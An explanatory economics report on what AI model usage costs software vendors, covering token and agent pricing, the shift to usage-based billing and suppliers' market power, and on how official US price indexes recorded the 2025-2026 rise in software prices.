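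### What one request costs

Suppose the dental program gains an AI assistant, and a receptionist asks it who could take a cancelled appointment tomorrow. The program sends the question to a model company, along with the waiting list, the day's bookings and some standing instructions. The model generates an answer, which the program shows to the receptionist. The model company bills the software vendor by the token, a piece of text about the size of a word or part of one.

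According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, a model has to run once for every token it writes, which occupies the chip for much longer per token than reading does. Anthropic therefore charges roughly five times as much for output as for input.

Suppose the vendor pays $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens then costs 4 cents for input and 1 cent for output. The receptionist's own question costs far less than a cent. A practice that asks 200 questions a month raises the vendor's running cost by $10, from $20 to $30.

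Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the vendor pays for that text even if the customer never sees it. In a range of standard tests, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that hidden reasoning typically took up 94.7% of the spending on generated text. The share would be lower for a feature that writes long documents. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that even models from the same company respond differently when a developer leaves the reasoning settings blank. Two models with the same price per token can therefore produce quite different bills.

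Agents cost more because they take many steps and reread the whole conversation at each one. Suppose the practice asks an agent to rearrange next month's calendar. The conversation starts at 20,000 tokens, and each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of which the agent writes. Model companies give a steep discount, assumed here to be 90%, on text they have recently processed.

| What the vendor pays for | Tokens | Cost |
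|---|---|---|
| Reading new text | 58,000 | $0.12 |
| Rereading earlier text | 722,000 | $0.14 |
| Writing | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| Total | 790,000 | $0.36 |

This task costs as much as seven questions. With 40 steps it would cost $0.85, more than twice as much, because the model rereads a longer conversation in the later steps.

Quesma, a company that publishes a guide to Claude Code's prices, itemised one developer's day of coding in July 2026, which came to $180.91 at list prices. Nearly half of that, $85.95, was for rereading text the model had already processed, while the developer's typed or dictated instructions cost one cent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 coding problems and found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. In the most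 expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

### Why a flat fee stops working

Ordinary software companies have kept a gross margin of 75% or more for decades. The table shows how AI requests at 5 cents each affect the dental program's margin if its price stays at $100 a month.

| AI requests per practice, per month | Running cost | Gross margin | Price that would restore an 80% margin |
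|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 80% | $100 |
| 200 | $30 | 70% | $150 |
| 800 | $60 | 40% | $300 |
| 1,800 | $110 | −10% | $550 |

A lower gross margin doesn't always mean less profit. If the vendor spends $10 per practice on AI and raises its price by $10, its gross margin falls to 73%, but it still earns $80 from each practice.

Many companies that sell mainly AI products are private and publish no accounts, so the evidence on their margins is often indirect. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, sells subscriptions and buys much of its computing from model companies. In July 2026 it stopped showing individual subscribers the dollar value of the usage their plan included. In a forum thread started by Bingojr (2026), *Usage Page $$ to Token Amount?*, a Cursor employee said that these amounts had often exceeded the price of the plan. If Cursor paid its suppliers that much, it would lose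 money on those subscribers before paying its own staff. It may pay less, since it also runs models of its own.

The model companies' own subscriptions have the same problem. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the developer Willison (2026) calculated that he had used $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days on two subscriptions costing $200 in total. The $2,180 is based on API prices, the companies' list prices for direct access to their models. The companies lost money on him only if the computing cost them more than about 9% of those prices.

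A few such customers can make a flat fee unprofitable. Suppose a vendor charges 100 users $20 a month each. Ninety of them use $5 of computing and ten use $200, so the vendor collects $2,000 and spends $2,450. Raising the fee to $30 would cover the cost if everyone stayed. But if half of the light users left, the vendor would collect $1,650 and spend $2,225, and its loss would grow from $450 to $575.

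Bai and colleagues stress a different difficulty, that nobody can tell in advance what a task will cost. The most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and models consistently underestimated their own use. A later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), found a smaller spread of 1.34 times between identical runs and concluded that a vendor can predict the distribution of costs cheaply. A vendor that handles thousands of tasks mainly needs to know the average, so unpredictable runs are less of a threat to a flat fee than heavy users, who have the most reason to subscribe and stay.

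### The move to usage charges

Vendors usually solve this by charging for use, often on top of a smaller fee per user. If the vendor in the last example charged $10 a month plus the cost of computing, light users would pay $15 instead of $20, heavy users would pay $210, and the vendor would earn $1,000 after paying for computing. Most customers would pay less for the same product, although the vendor's total revenue would rise by 73%.

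Anthropic says its plan for large companies now charges a fee per user that includes no usage, and bills every token at API rates. Willison puts the fee at $20 a month and cites a company spokesperson who dated the change to November 2025. Customers on older plans move to the new one when they renew, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. OpenAI switched its coding agent, Codex, to token-based charges in April 2026.

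Usage charges move the risk of a large bill from the seller to the customer. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* therefore explains how to cap spending for a company, a team or one employee. An employee who reaches the cap can't send more requests until an administrator raises it or the next month begins. Customers who once paid a fixed monthly fee now have to decide which work is worth the cost of the computing.

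Cursor moved most of its customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and some received much higher quotes when they renewed in 2026. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, and the two settled on $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva both faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before.

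| The consulting firm's price | Per year | Per licence, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract | $200,000 | $21 |
| Cursor's first offer | $1,500,000 | $156 |
| Settlement | $250,000 | $26 |

A buyer could not have learned any of this from Cursor's published prices. They were $20, $60 and $200 a month for individuals and $40 per user for teams, plus a base fee, and DevTools Review's *Cursor Pricing 2026* (2026) recorded no change in them by September. The settlement suggests that Cursor either had room to lower its first offer or preferred a thin margin to losing the customer.

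Cheaper terms at Cursor did not reduce the consulting firm's total spending. The firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, 40 times what it had agreed to pay Cursor and up from almost nothing a year earlier.

### Claude Code's bill per developer

In April 2026 Anthropic raised its published estimate of what companies spend on its coding agent, Claude Code, from $6 to $13 per developer per day. Its documentation, *Manage costs effectively*, listed the $6 figure in July 2025 and the $13 figure in August 2026.

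| Cost per developer | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | $6 | $13 |
| Daily cost that 90% of users stay below | $12 | $30 |
| Average per month | $50–60 | $150–250 |

*A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the lower figure was current only weeks before the change. But that figure was at least nine months old by then, so the increase probably built up gradually. Rojas also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had not changed its prices or product and was reporting real usage.

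The monthly figures rose faster than the daily ones. Dividing the monthly figures by the daily ones gives eight to ten days of use a month in 2025 and 12 to 19 in 2026, so developers seem to be using the tool more heavily and more often. More expensive models can't explain the rise. Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as its predecessor and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 about 1.4 times as much, but both came out around the time of the update or later.

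Some bills are also much larger than the average. The company that He and colleagues studied was paying $856 per developer per month by April, and Futurism mentions one employee who spent over $150,000 on tokens in a month. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, wrote that its subscription plans "weren't built for this", according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic more than doubles its public estimate* (2026).

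For an employer, $200 a month is 1.6% of a developer's $150,000 salary, so a small gain in output covers it. That expense is a much bigger problem for a software vendor that wants to include a similar agent in a $20 subscription.

### Cheaper models and longer tasks

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, earlier estimated that the price of the cheapest model able to reach a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

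*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports slower price declines because it follows classes of model instead of fixed scores. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or declines of 47% and 36% a year. A buyer who stays in one class also gets a better model each year. A buyer who needs only a fixed level of ability can save more by moving down a class once the cheaper models are good enough.

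At those rates, a feature that stays the same soon costs little to run. If the dental assistant runs on economy models and practices keep asking 200 questions a month, the $10 running cost falls to about $5.30 after one year and $2.80 after two. For the bill to stay at $10, use would have to grow by 88% a year, or by 56% with mid-range models.

Use has grown faster than that where agents have replaced chat. In the earlier example, moving from a question to a 20-step task multiplied the cost by seven. Anthropic says that running a team of agents in Claude Code uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that newer training methods improve models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so running them will remain costly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any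 given level of ability falls fast and that the data behind Ord's argument are thin.

A software vendor can offer last year's assistant at a falling cost, but if competitors switch to agents running on the newest models, it may have to follow them or lose customers. Unlike the spending on new features in Sutton's account, running these agents raises marginal cost, so customers are likely to pay for some of the increase.

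### Two ways for a supplier to charge

The price of computing also depends on the power of the model companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, describes AI as an input that many firms buy from one powerful foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee, which grows with a firm's output, and an access fee, which each firm pays just to use the technology. The firms sell products that differ, set their prices at a fixed multiple of marginal cost, and enter the market until another firm could not cover its fixed costs.

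A usage fee is part of a firm's marginal cost, so a higher fee raises the price. Suppose a firm charges 1.25 times its marginal cost, and each unit costs it $4 in AI fees and $16 in other costs, so the price is $25. If the supplier doubles its fee to $8, marginal cost rises to $24 and the price to $30, so customers pay $5 more after a $4 fee increase.

An access fee harms customers by reducing the number of firms. Suppose customers spend $1 million a month on the firms' products. With a multiple of 1.25, a fifth of that, or $200,000, is margin, enough to cover the fixed costs of five firms at $40,000 each. An access fee of $10,000 raises each firm's fixed cost to $50,000, so only four survive. The price of each product stays at $25, but customers have less choice. Under the model's demand assumptions, losing one firm in five harms them as much as a price rise of about 6%.

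Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopoly supplier typically sets its two fees as high as it can before firms would go back to working without AI. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other, so they argue that regulation has to cover both. The chapter focuses on how these fees affect wages and national income, and it uses a theoretical model with no estimates from real markets.

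Anthropic's plan for large companies charges per user and per token. The per-user charge is a weak example of an access fee, because a newcomer with few staff pays little. A contract with a minimum spend would be a closer example, because a newcomer with ten customers might have to commit to as much as a rival with a thousand.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Model companies also sell their own applications. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the $37 billion business market for AI models at the end of 2025. All three companies' terms of service restrict the use of their models to build competing products. Google's and OpenAI's terms focus on competing models, while Anthropic's cover any competing product it has not approved.

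Anthropic has enforced its policy several times. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding application, when OpenAI was about to buy it. It later withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used the models to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. All three companies made their own models or were about to be bought by a company that did. These cases don't show that Anthropic would cut off an ordinary software vendor, but Brookings argues that Anthropic's terms would allow it.

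A supplier can also put pressure on a rival without cutting it off. Willison paid $200 for tokens that would have cost $2,180 at API prices. A company that bought the same tokens at API prices and resold them inside its own coding tool would lose nearly $2,000 a month on a customer like him if it matched the $200 subscription. Large buyers negotiate discounts, but a newcomer might not get one.

Cursor has responded by making its own models. Popa (2026), in *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models*, reports that Cursor could launch a plan in India at about a third of the price of its $20 plan because the new plan doesn't use models from OpenAI or Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which would also give Cursor an owner that makes models. Few other software vendors can make their own models or join a company that does.

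Brookings doubts that American competition law would stop a model company from refusing to supply a rival, and recommends a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. It also doubts that refusals would currently work, because a software company that loses one model can move to another of similar quality. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which have a stake in AI.

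### Whether customers will be able to leave

Narayanan and Kapur think competition will push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. Their reasons closely match Bertrand's conditions for a price war. Several companies offer similar models, public tests make the similarity easy to see, and routing programs let customers change supplier easily. Model companies couldn't easily make up for thin margins with larger sales. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that, at a 5% profit margin, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years would take revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year.

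Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect the model companies to sell products that are harder for customers to switch away from than a model. These could include an assistant that stores a company's documents, past conversations and working procedures, or an AI "digital worker" that joins every team and learns how the company operates. Unless the customer can take that knowledge elsewhere, they argue, the digital worker would in effect be an employee the customer cannot fire. The model companies have already begun to offer contracts with committed spending and prepaid credits.

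Some of these efforts may fail. Narayanan and Kapur say that large customers will demand, before signing, the right to switch suppliers, and that established systems such as Salesforce's often hold the most valuable records. Model companies also struggle to charge by results, because a fee for each customer complaint resolved would encourage them to close complaints without solving them. Attempts to build marketplaces of add-ons, which could create network effects, have so far done little to keep customers.

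Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that no supplier will gain lasting control. Training the best model is extremely expensive, but training an equally good one six months later costs far less. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, regularly catch up in this way, and Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue. They also argue that having many users no longer gives a company a decisive lead, because progress now depends more on well-designed practice environments than on user data. They add that some market power may be useful because it rewards companies for developing better models.

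Prices give some support to this view. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in early 2025, reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Constantin reports that some companies have cut their coding bills by up to 97% by replacing proprietary agents with open-source ones. Palazzolo, in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting*, reports that many large customers are renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers.

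The price rises of April 2026 are evidence against this. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged more for their newest models while older and open-weight models were available for less, so enough customers must have thought the better quality was worth the higher price. Narayanan and Kapur attribute some of the suppliers' current strength to a shortage of computing power, which they expect to be temporary.

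A supplier can charge more when its customers would lose more by using the next best model. Suppose an open-weight model could answer the dental assistant's questions for $2 per practice a month, and its slightly worse answers would make the program worth $3 a month less to the practice. The vendor would pay at most $5 a month for the best model, even if only one company made it. If a company's developers would each lose $500 of useful work a month with the open-weight model, the supplier of the best one could charge up to $500 a month more per developer. Vendors of simple programs are therefore fairly well protected from high model prices, but vendors of coding agents and other demanding tools are not.

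## What software prices have done since AI coding tools spread

Consumer software prices rose faster between late 2025 and mid-2026 than ever before in official American statistics, as coding agents were spreading. But the category also includes flash drives, and statisticians do not adjust for the AI features that sellers were adding, so economists disagree about how much more expensive software really became. Prices of business applications also rose, but by less.

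### How a price index follows a program

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks what households pay, and the producer price index (PPI), which tracks what sellers receive, including from other businesses. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which the Federal Reserve uses for its inflation target. For many years the BEA used the CPI figures for consumer software in the PCE index.

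Software price indexes mostly follow matched models. A price collector picks one program from one seller and records its price every month. If the program disappears, the collector replaces it with another, and from then on the index counts only the new program's price changes.

This method can capture improvements in quality without anyone measuring them. Suppose a shop sells version 1 of a photo editor for $100, then releases version 2 at $120 with new features worth $30 to buyers. Buyers will then pay at most $90 for version 1, so the shop cuts the price to $90. The index falls by 10%, even though version 2 costs more than version 1 did.

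This mechanism fails for subscriptions because the new version replaces the old one immediately. Suppose the photo editor costs $10 a month and is worth exactly $10 to its users. The seller adds features worth $3 and raises the price to $12. Subscribers now pay $12 for $13 worth of software, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 8%, but the index rises by 20%.

### The break in November 2025

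In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note published in May 2026, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran examined the category that covers consumer software. Prices in that category had fallen by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years. The index fell from about 250 in 2000 to 65 in 2025 (*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data*), so software that cost $100 in 2000 cost about $26 in 2025. Barbarino and colleagues attribute the decline to downloads replacing discs, outsourcing to low-cost countries, and competition from free web programs that earn money from advertising.

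The index rose 20% from November 2025 to March 2026. At that pace, it would rise 73% in a year, an annual rate nearly three times the previous record.

The rise in software prices mattered to the Federal Reserve because software makes up 1.2% of core PCE, the price index that excludes food and energy. The rise added about two-thirds of a percentage point to a core inflation rate of 4.4%. Software's weight in the core CPI is only 0.035% because the two indexes use different sources. For the CPI, the BLS surveys households, which reported spending an average of $27.52 on software, $3.48 on apps and $3.75 on portable memory in 2024. For PCE, the BEA uses what companies say they sell to consumers, which came to $94.7 billion in 2017, or about $750 per household.

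Part of the gap may come from software that families buy for work, which the household survey asks them to leave out, and from purchases people forget. The BEA's category also includes some hosting services. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the agencies are measuring different purchases, and that the BEA applied a price series based on the smaller set to the larger one.

### Flash drives in the software basket

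Unlike the BEA's category, the CPI category includes blank discs and flash drives. AI data centres have driven up demand for flash memory, and its global price more than doubled in a year. Barbarino and colleagues searched online shops and found that prices had risen 69% since November for the 20 best-selling flash drives and 10% for Blu-ray discs, but had hardly changed for blank CDs and DVDs.

BLS doesn't publish the share of its sample that consists of flash drives and discs. The household survey suggests 11%. Barbarino and colleagues also estimated the share statistically, from how closely the category followed producer prices for software and for storage devices, and got 30% for recent data. They averaged the four kinds of storage equally and found a price rise of 19.5%, or an annual rate of 70.6%. With a 30% share, storage contributed 21 of the 73 percentage points, leaving 52.

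This correction appears to contain an error. Subtracting the 21 points treats storage as if it were still in the basket but its price had not changed. Without storage, the basket would be all software, and by the note's own figures software prices rose at an annual rate of 74%. Storage prices rose about as fast, so removing them barely changes the average.

Storage would matter more if households mostly bought flash drives, which is plausible now that few people use blank discs. The table shows how much software prices must have risen under different assumptions, given the actual four-month changes.

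| Storage items in the sample | Storage as a share of the sample | Rise in storage prices | Implied rise in software prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of drives and discs | 30% | 19.5% | 20% |
| Flash drives only | 11% | 69% | 14% |
| Flash drives only | 30% | 69% | −1% |

Consumer software prices could therefore have risen by a fifth in four months or not at all, depending on a share that outsiders can only estimate. Producer prices for business applications rose about 8% between December and March, which makes the −1% estimate look too low.

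### The dispute over quality

Barbarino and colleagues describe two further problems. One is that sellers have changed how they charge. When a vendor replaces a one-off licence with a subscription, the product the price collector was tracking disappears. Many vendors also include AI features in a flat fee and raise the fee as customers use those features more. The index records a higher price, although part of the increase pays for more computing per customer.

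The other problem is that BLS does not adjust software prices for quality. To estimate the effect of such an adjustment, the researchers compared successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 test results. Scores improved by an average of 39.4% between the models available in November and those available in March. The researchers then assumed that a quarter of this gain reached ordinary consumer software, making it 9.85% better in four months, an annual rate of 32.6%. Dividing the measured rise in software prices by this improvement (1.743 ÷ 1.326) lowers the annual rate of increase from 74% to 31%.

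The table shows the note's corrections for the whole category and adds the change over the four months. The corrected figures include the questionable subtraction for storage.

| Version of the index | Annual rate | Change over the four months |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 73.1% | 20.1% |
| Without the contribution from storage | 52.0% | 15.0% |
| Also counting a quarter of AI gains as better software | 22.0% | 6.9% |
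| Also counting half of AI gains as better software | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| If the old trend had continued | −5.3% | −1.8% |

The last row is the extreme case, in which measurement error explains the entire break. Barbarino and colleagues conclude that between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution to core inflation may be measurement error.

The quality correction relies on AI models' test scores, which are a weak proxy for software quality. A model that scores higher on coding or medical tests may add little to a household budgeting program, and many consumer programs don't use AI at all. The researchers accept that the test scores probably overstate the improvement. The index can also miss declines in quality. If a $20 plan that allowed 500 AI requests a month now allows 250, the price per request has doubled but the published price is the same.

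The hedonic method that economists used on spreadsheets would be harder to apply now, because so many vendors added AI features at about the same time. Some correction for quality is reasonable, since many subscriptions gained useful features, but the note doesn't establish how large it should be.

### The rise slows

Consumer software prices kept rising into the summer. Phillips (2026), in *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)*, reported a record increase of 14.5% over the year to May. Hoenig (2026), in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, gave increases of 17% for the year to June and 21% for the first half of 2026. Because the half-year increase was larger than the full-year one, prices must have fallen by about 3% in the second half of 2025, so part of the 2026 increase reversed that fall.

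Prices in the category have fallen recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026), published in November, reports a fall of 2.2% in August, a rise of 0.4% in September and a fall of 1.5% in October. Together these changes amount to a drop of 3.3%, a small part of the earlier rise. BLS gives the October change a standard error of 1.27 percentage points, so that month's fall could be chance. There is no 12-month figure for October because a government shutdown stopped BLS from collecting prices in October 2025.

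The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) planned to stop relying on the CPI category alone from 30 September. Its new software index would combine that category with producer prices for game publishing and for hosting services, according to *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). Wells Fargo economists calculated in FXStreet's *New inflation methodology, same-ish result* (2026) that a simple average of the three would cut the 12-month rise to May from 14.5% to 6.8%, which implies that the two producer indexes had risen by only about 3% on average. The BEA doesn't publish the real weights.

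Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) called this and two related changes technically defensible but awkwardly timed, with inflation above target and the independence of the statistical agencies under attack. Wells Fargo found that the same changes would have made core inflation slightly higher in early 2024, which is evidence that the method was not chosen to make inflation look lower. The new index should match what households buy more closely, but it still includes some flash drives, and the BEA announced no adjustment for AI features.

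### What publishers receive

Producer prices have been steadier, and they leave out flash drives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026), which covers everything software publishers sell, stood at 97.6 in January 2026, compared with 100 in December 1997. Another Bureau version of the index, with a later starting date, rose by 1.7% from January to May, which would put the first index at about 99. Overall consumer prices more than doubled over those 28 years, so software now costs roughly half as much relative to other things as it did in 1997.

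Price changes differ widely between kinds of software, which the overall index doesn't show. Application software is programs people use for a task, such as accounting, while system software, such as an operating system, runs the computer itself.

| What publishers sell | December 2025 | January 2026 | Latest available | Change since December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application software (1997 = 100) | 109.4 | 115.7 | 117.8 in April | +7.8% |
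| System and application software, without games or support (2022 = 100) | 111.7 | 107.9 | 110.2 in March | −1.3% |
| Maintenance and support (1997 = 100) | 223.4 | 218.0 | 217.6 in April | −2.6% |
| Everything software publishers sell (1997 = 100) | 101.3 | 97.6 | About 99 in May | −2.1% |

Application software prices rose 5.8% in January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while its combined index for system and application software fell 3.4%. System software must therefore have become much cheaper. The cause isn't clear from the data, and a change in one large seller's terms could account for it.

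Maintenance and support are the only items in the table whose price has roughly doubled since 1997, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People do much of that work, and their wages have risen with the general cost of living. AI support agents and cheaper bug-fixing should reduce that cost. The 2.6% fall in price since December could be an early effect, but it is also small enough to be an ordinary fluctuation.

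Nearly all of the rise in application prices came in January and February, after which prices were flat. Barbarino and colleagues note that similar patterns in 2023 and 2024 suggest seasonal pricing, as would happen if many vendors changed their prices at the start of the year. But O'Trakoun (2026), *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, reports that application prices rose 8.5% over the year to May, the most in data going back to 1998. Seasonal pricing can't explain that figure, because a 12-month comparison starts and ends at the same time of year, so the vendors' usual price rises were unusually large in 2026.

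About half of that increase matches general inflation. Consumer prices overall rose 4.2% over the same 12 months, so application software became about 4% more expensive relative to everything else.

### What an index misses

These indexes are poor at detecting cheap new products. Suppose 100 people pay $10 a month for a note-taking program, and 30 of them move to a free one that a single developer wrote with a coding agent. The average price the 100 people pay falls from $10 to $7, but the index still tracks the $10 program, so it records no change. If the price collector later switches to the free program, the index leaves out the $10 difference and counts only later price changes.

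An index also misses tools that companies write for themselves, because nobody buys them. The official series therefore show that vendors raised the prices of existing business applications, but not whether customers who switched or built their own tools now pay less.

Spending figures don't fill this gap, because spending combines price with quantity. Americans spend roughly $18 trillion a year on the goods and services in core PCE, and software's 1.2% share is about $216 billion, 2.3 times what consumers spent on the category in 2017. Yet the price index was still about a fifth lower than in 2017, even after the surge. By the official measure, people were buying about three times as much software as in 2017. Forecasts of software budgets also need price separated from quantity before anyone uses them as evidence on prices. If a company's software bill grows by 15% while the prices of its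 programs rise by 8%, it is also buying 6% more software.

### Published prices at large vendors

Microsoft announced in December 2025 that it would raise the US per-user monthly list prices of most of its business packages from 1 July 2026.

| Package | Old price | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 F1, for frontline workers | $2.25 | $3 | 33% |
| Microsoft 365 F3, for frontline workers | $8 | $10 | 25% |
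| Business Basic | $6 | $7 | 17% |
| Business Standard | $12.50 | $14 | 12% |
| Business Premium | $22 | $22 | None |
| Office 365 E3 | $23 | $26 | 13% |
| Microsoft 365 E3 | $36 | $39 | 8% |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $57 | $60 | 5% |

Microsoft justified the rises by pointing to added security, device-management and AI chat features. Inflation also explains part of them. Microsoft last raised the price of Microsoft 365 E3 in March 2022, from $32 to $36. Consumer prices rose by about 16% between then and July 2026, so $36 in 2022 was equivalent to nearly $42. The new price of $39 is therefore lower than the 2022 price in real terms.

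Other vendors raised prices earlier. Salesforce increased the list prices of its two main editions by an average of 6% in August 2025. Several companies also added AI to an existing subscription and charged more for the whole package, as Hwang observed. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant, previously a $20 add-on, to its Workspace office package and raised the price of the Business Standard plan from $12 to $14 per user a month. A company that had been buying both now paid $14 instead of $32, while a company that didn't want Gemini paid 17% more. Whether a price collector records Workspace as cheaper therefore depends on which customer they follow.

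Microsoft's consumer plans raise the same difficulty. In January 2025 the company added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 Personal and raised the US price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. For a limited time, existing subscribers could switch to a "Classic" plan without the AI at the old price. A price collector would have recorded a 43% rise by following the plan's name but no rise by following its features. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had not told about 2.7 million customers that they could switch.

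Adobe offered a similar choice. In June 2025 it added more AI features to its main package of creative programs in North America and raised the price from $59.99 to $69.99 a month. Existing subscribers could instead choose a version with less AI for $54.99, an 8% price cut for those who didn't use the AI features.

### Discounts and free releases

Companies usually announce price rises publicly but grant discounts privately, so evidence from announcements is biased towards rises. For example, the discounts on AI products that The Information reported in September 2026 don't appear on any price page. A discount on a new AI add-on also doesn't mean that the main product has become cheaper, because a vendor may cut the add-on's price to stop customers trying a rival's assistant while raising the price of the main subscription.

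Clear cases of a large vendor cutting its published price because of a rival built with AI are hard to find. The best-known free release of the period resembles Microsoft's free browser more than a price war among newcomers, since an established company gave away one product to sell another. In October 2025 the design company Canva made Affinity free. Affinity, a set of professional design programs that competes with Adobe's, had cost about $165 for a permanent licence to the full set. Canva had bought Affinity's maker the year before, and charges for the AI features through its own subscription.

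Private negotiations provide better evidence of pressure on prices. Cursor, for example, lowered the price it offered the consulting firm for renewal. But the pressure came from Anthropic, another well-funded company selling a coding agent, and there is no sign that cheap copies by small newcomers played a part.

Trackers that collect list prices from vendors' websites can miss price increases. DevTools Review's record of Cursor's published prices, for example, showed none of the steep renewal increases. These trackers also miss changes in usage limits. A tracker that gives every product equal weight counts a program with 500 customers as much as one with 5 million. A tracker that includes only products still on sale leaves out those that lost their customers to cheaper rivals.

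Comparisons between tools that are easy to copy and tools that are hard to copy need particular care, because the sorting is a matter of judgement. A compiler who already knows the prices can easily put a tool that has become more expensive in the "hard to copy" group. Flat prices for simple tools and steep rises for complicated ones would be a natural finding, since simple tools have more rivals and the AI in them usually costs less. But the comparison would be convincing only if someone had sorted the tools before the prices changed, much as Malo and colleagues chose their 12 products before looking for replacements.

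### Why prices went up

By the summer of 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve's regional banks had not found that AI was lowering prices. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, described that effect as possible but not yet evident. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, judged that AI-related factors were adding about as much to core inflation as tariffs. These economists studied the whole economy, where AI's main effect so far has been a shortage of chips and other equipment, but software vendors had other reasons to charge more.

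Higher computing costs explain price rises well for products that are mainly AI, such as coding agents, because the vendor pays for every request. They explain much less of the rise for ordinary business programs. Barbarino and colleagues report that producer prices for hosting and data processing have risen by only 1.9% a year on average since the pandemic, though each customer may also be using more computing. Microsoft's increases don't follow the likely cost of AI either. The cheapest packages had the steepest percentage rises, although their users probably make the fewest AI requests, and all three E-series packages in the table rose by $3. The full Copilot assistant, which costs the most to run, is sold separately.

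Better products explain some of the increase. In the earlier monopoly example, the price rose by only half of what the new features were worth, so customers can gain even when the price goes up. Google customers who were already paying for Gemini clearly gained. There is weaker evidence of a gain for people who received AI features they had not asked for. If most subscribers valued Copilot at more than $3 a month, Microsoft would have lost little by prominently advertising the Classic plan. But according to the Australian regulator, customers found out about that plan only if they began to cancel.

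Bundling AI with an existing program lets a vendor charge customers who would never have bought the AI separately. Suppose 10% of a vendor's customers would pay $20 a month for an assistant and the rest would pay nothing. Selling it separately would bring in an average of $2 a month per customer. Adding it to every subscription and raising the price by $3 a month would bring in $3 per customer if nobody left. Bundling works only if the customers who don't want the assistant find it too expensive or inconvenient to switch, so it depends on market power.

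Prices rose faster in 2026 than in earlier years, in most cases because AI features gave vendors a reason to revise them and general inflation of about 4% made increases easier to justify. Vendors' market power then determined how much of the increase customers would accept. Market power alone can't explain the faster rise, because large vendors already had it in earlier years, as VMware did before Broadcom bought the company.
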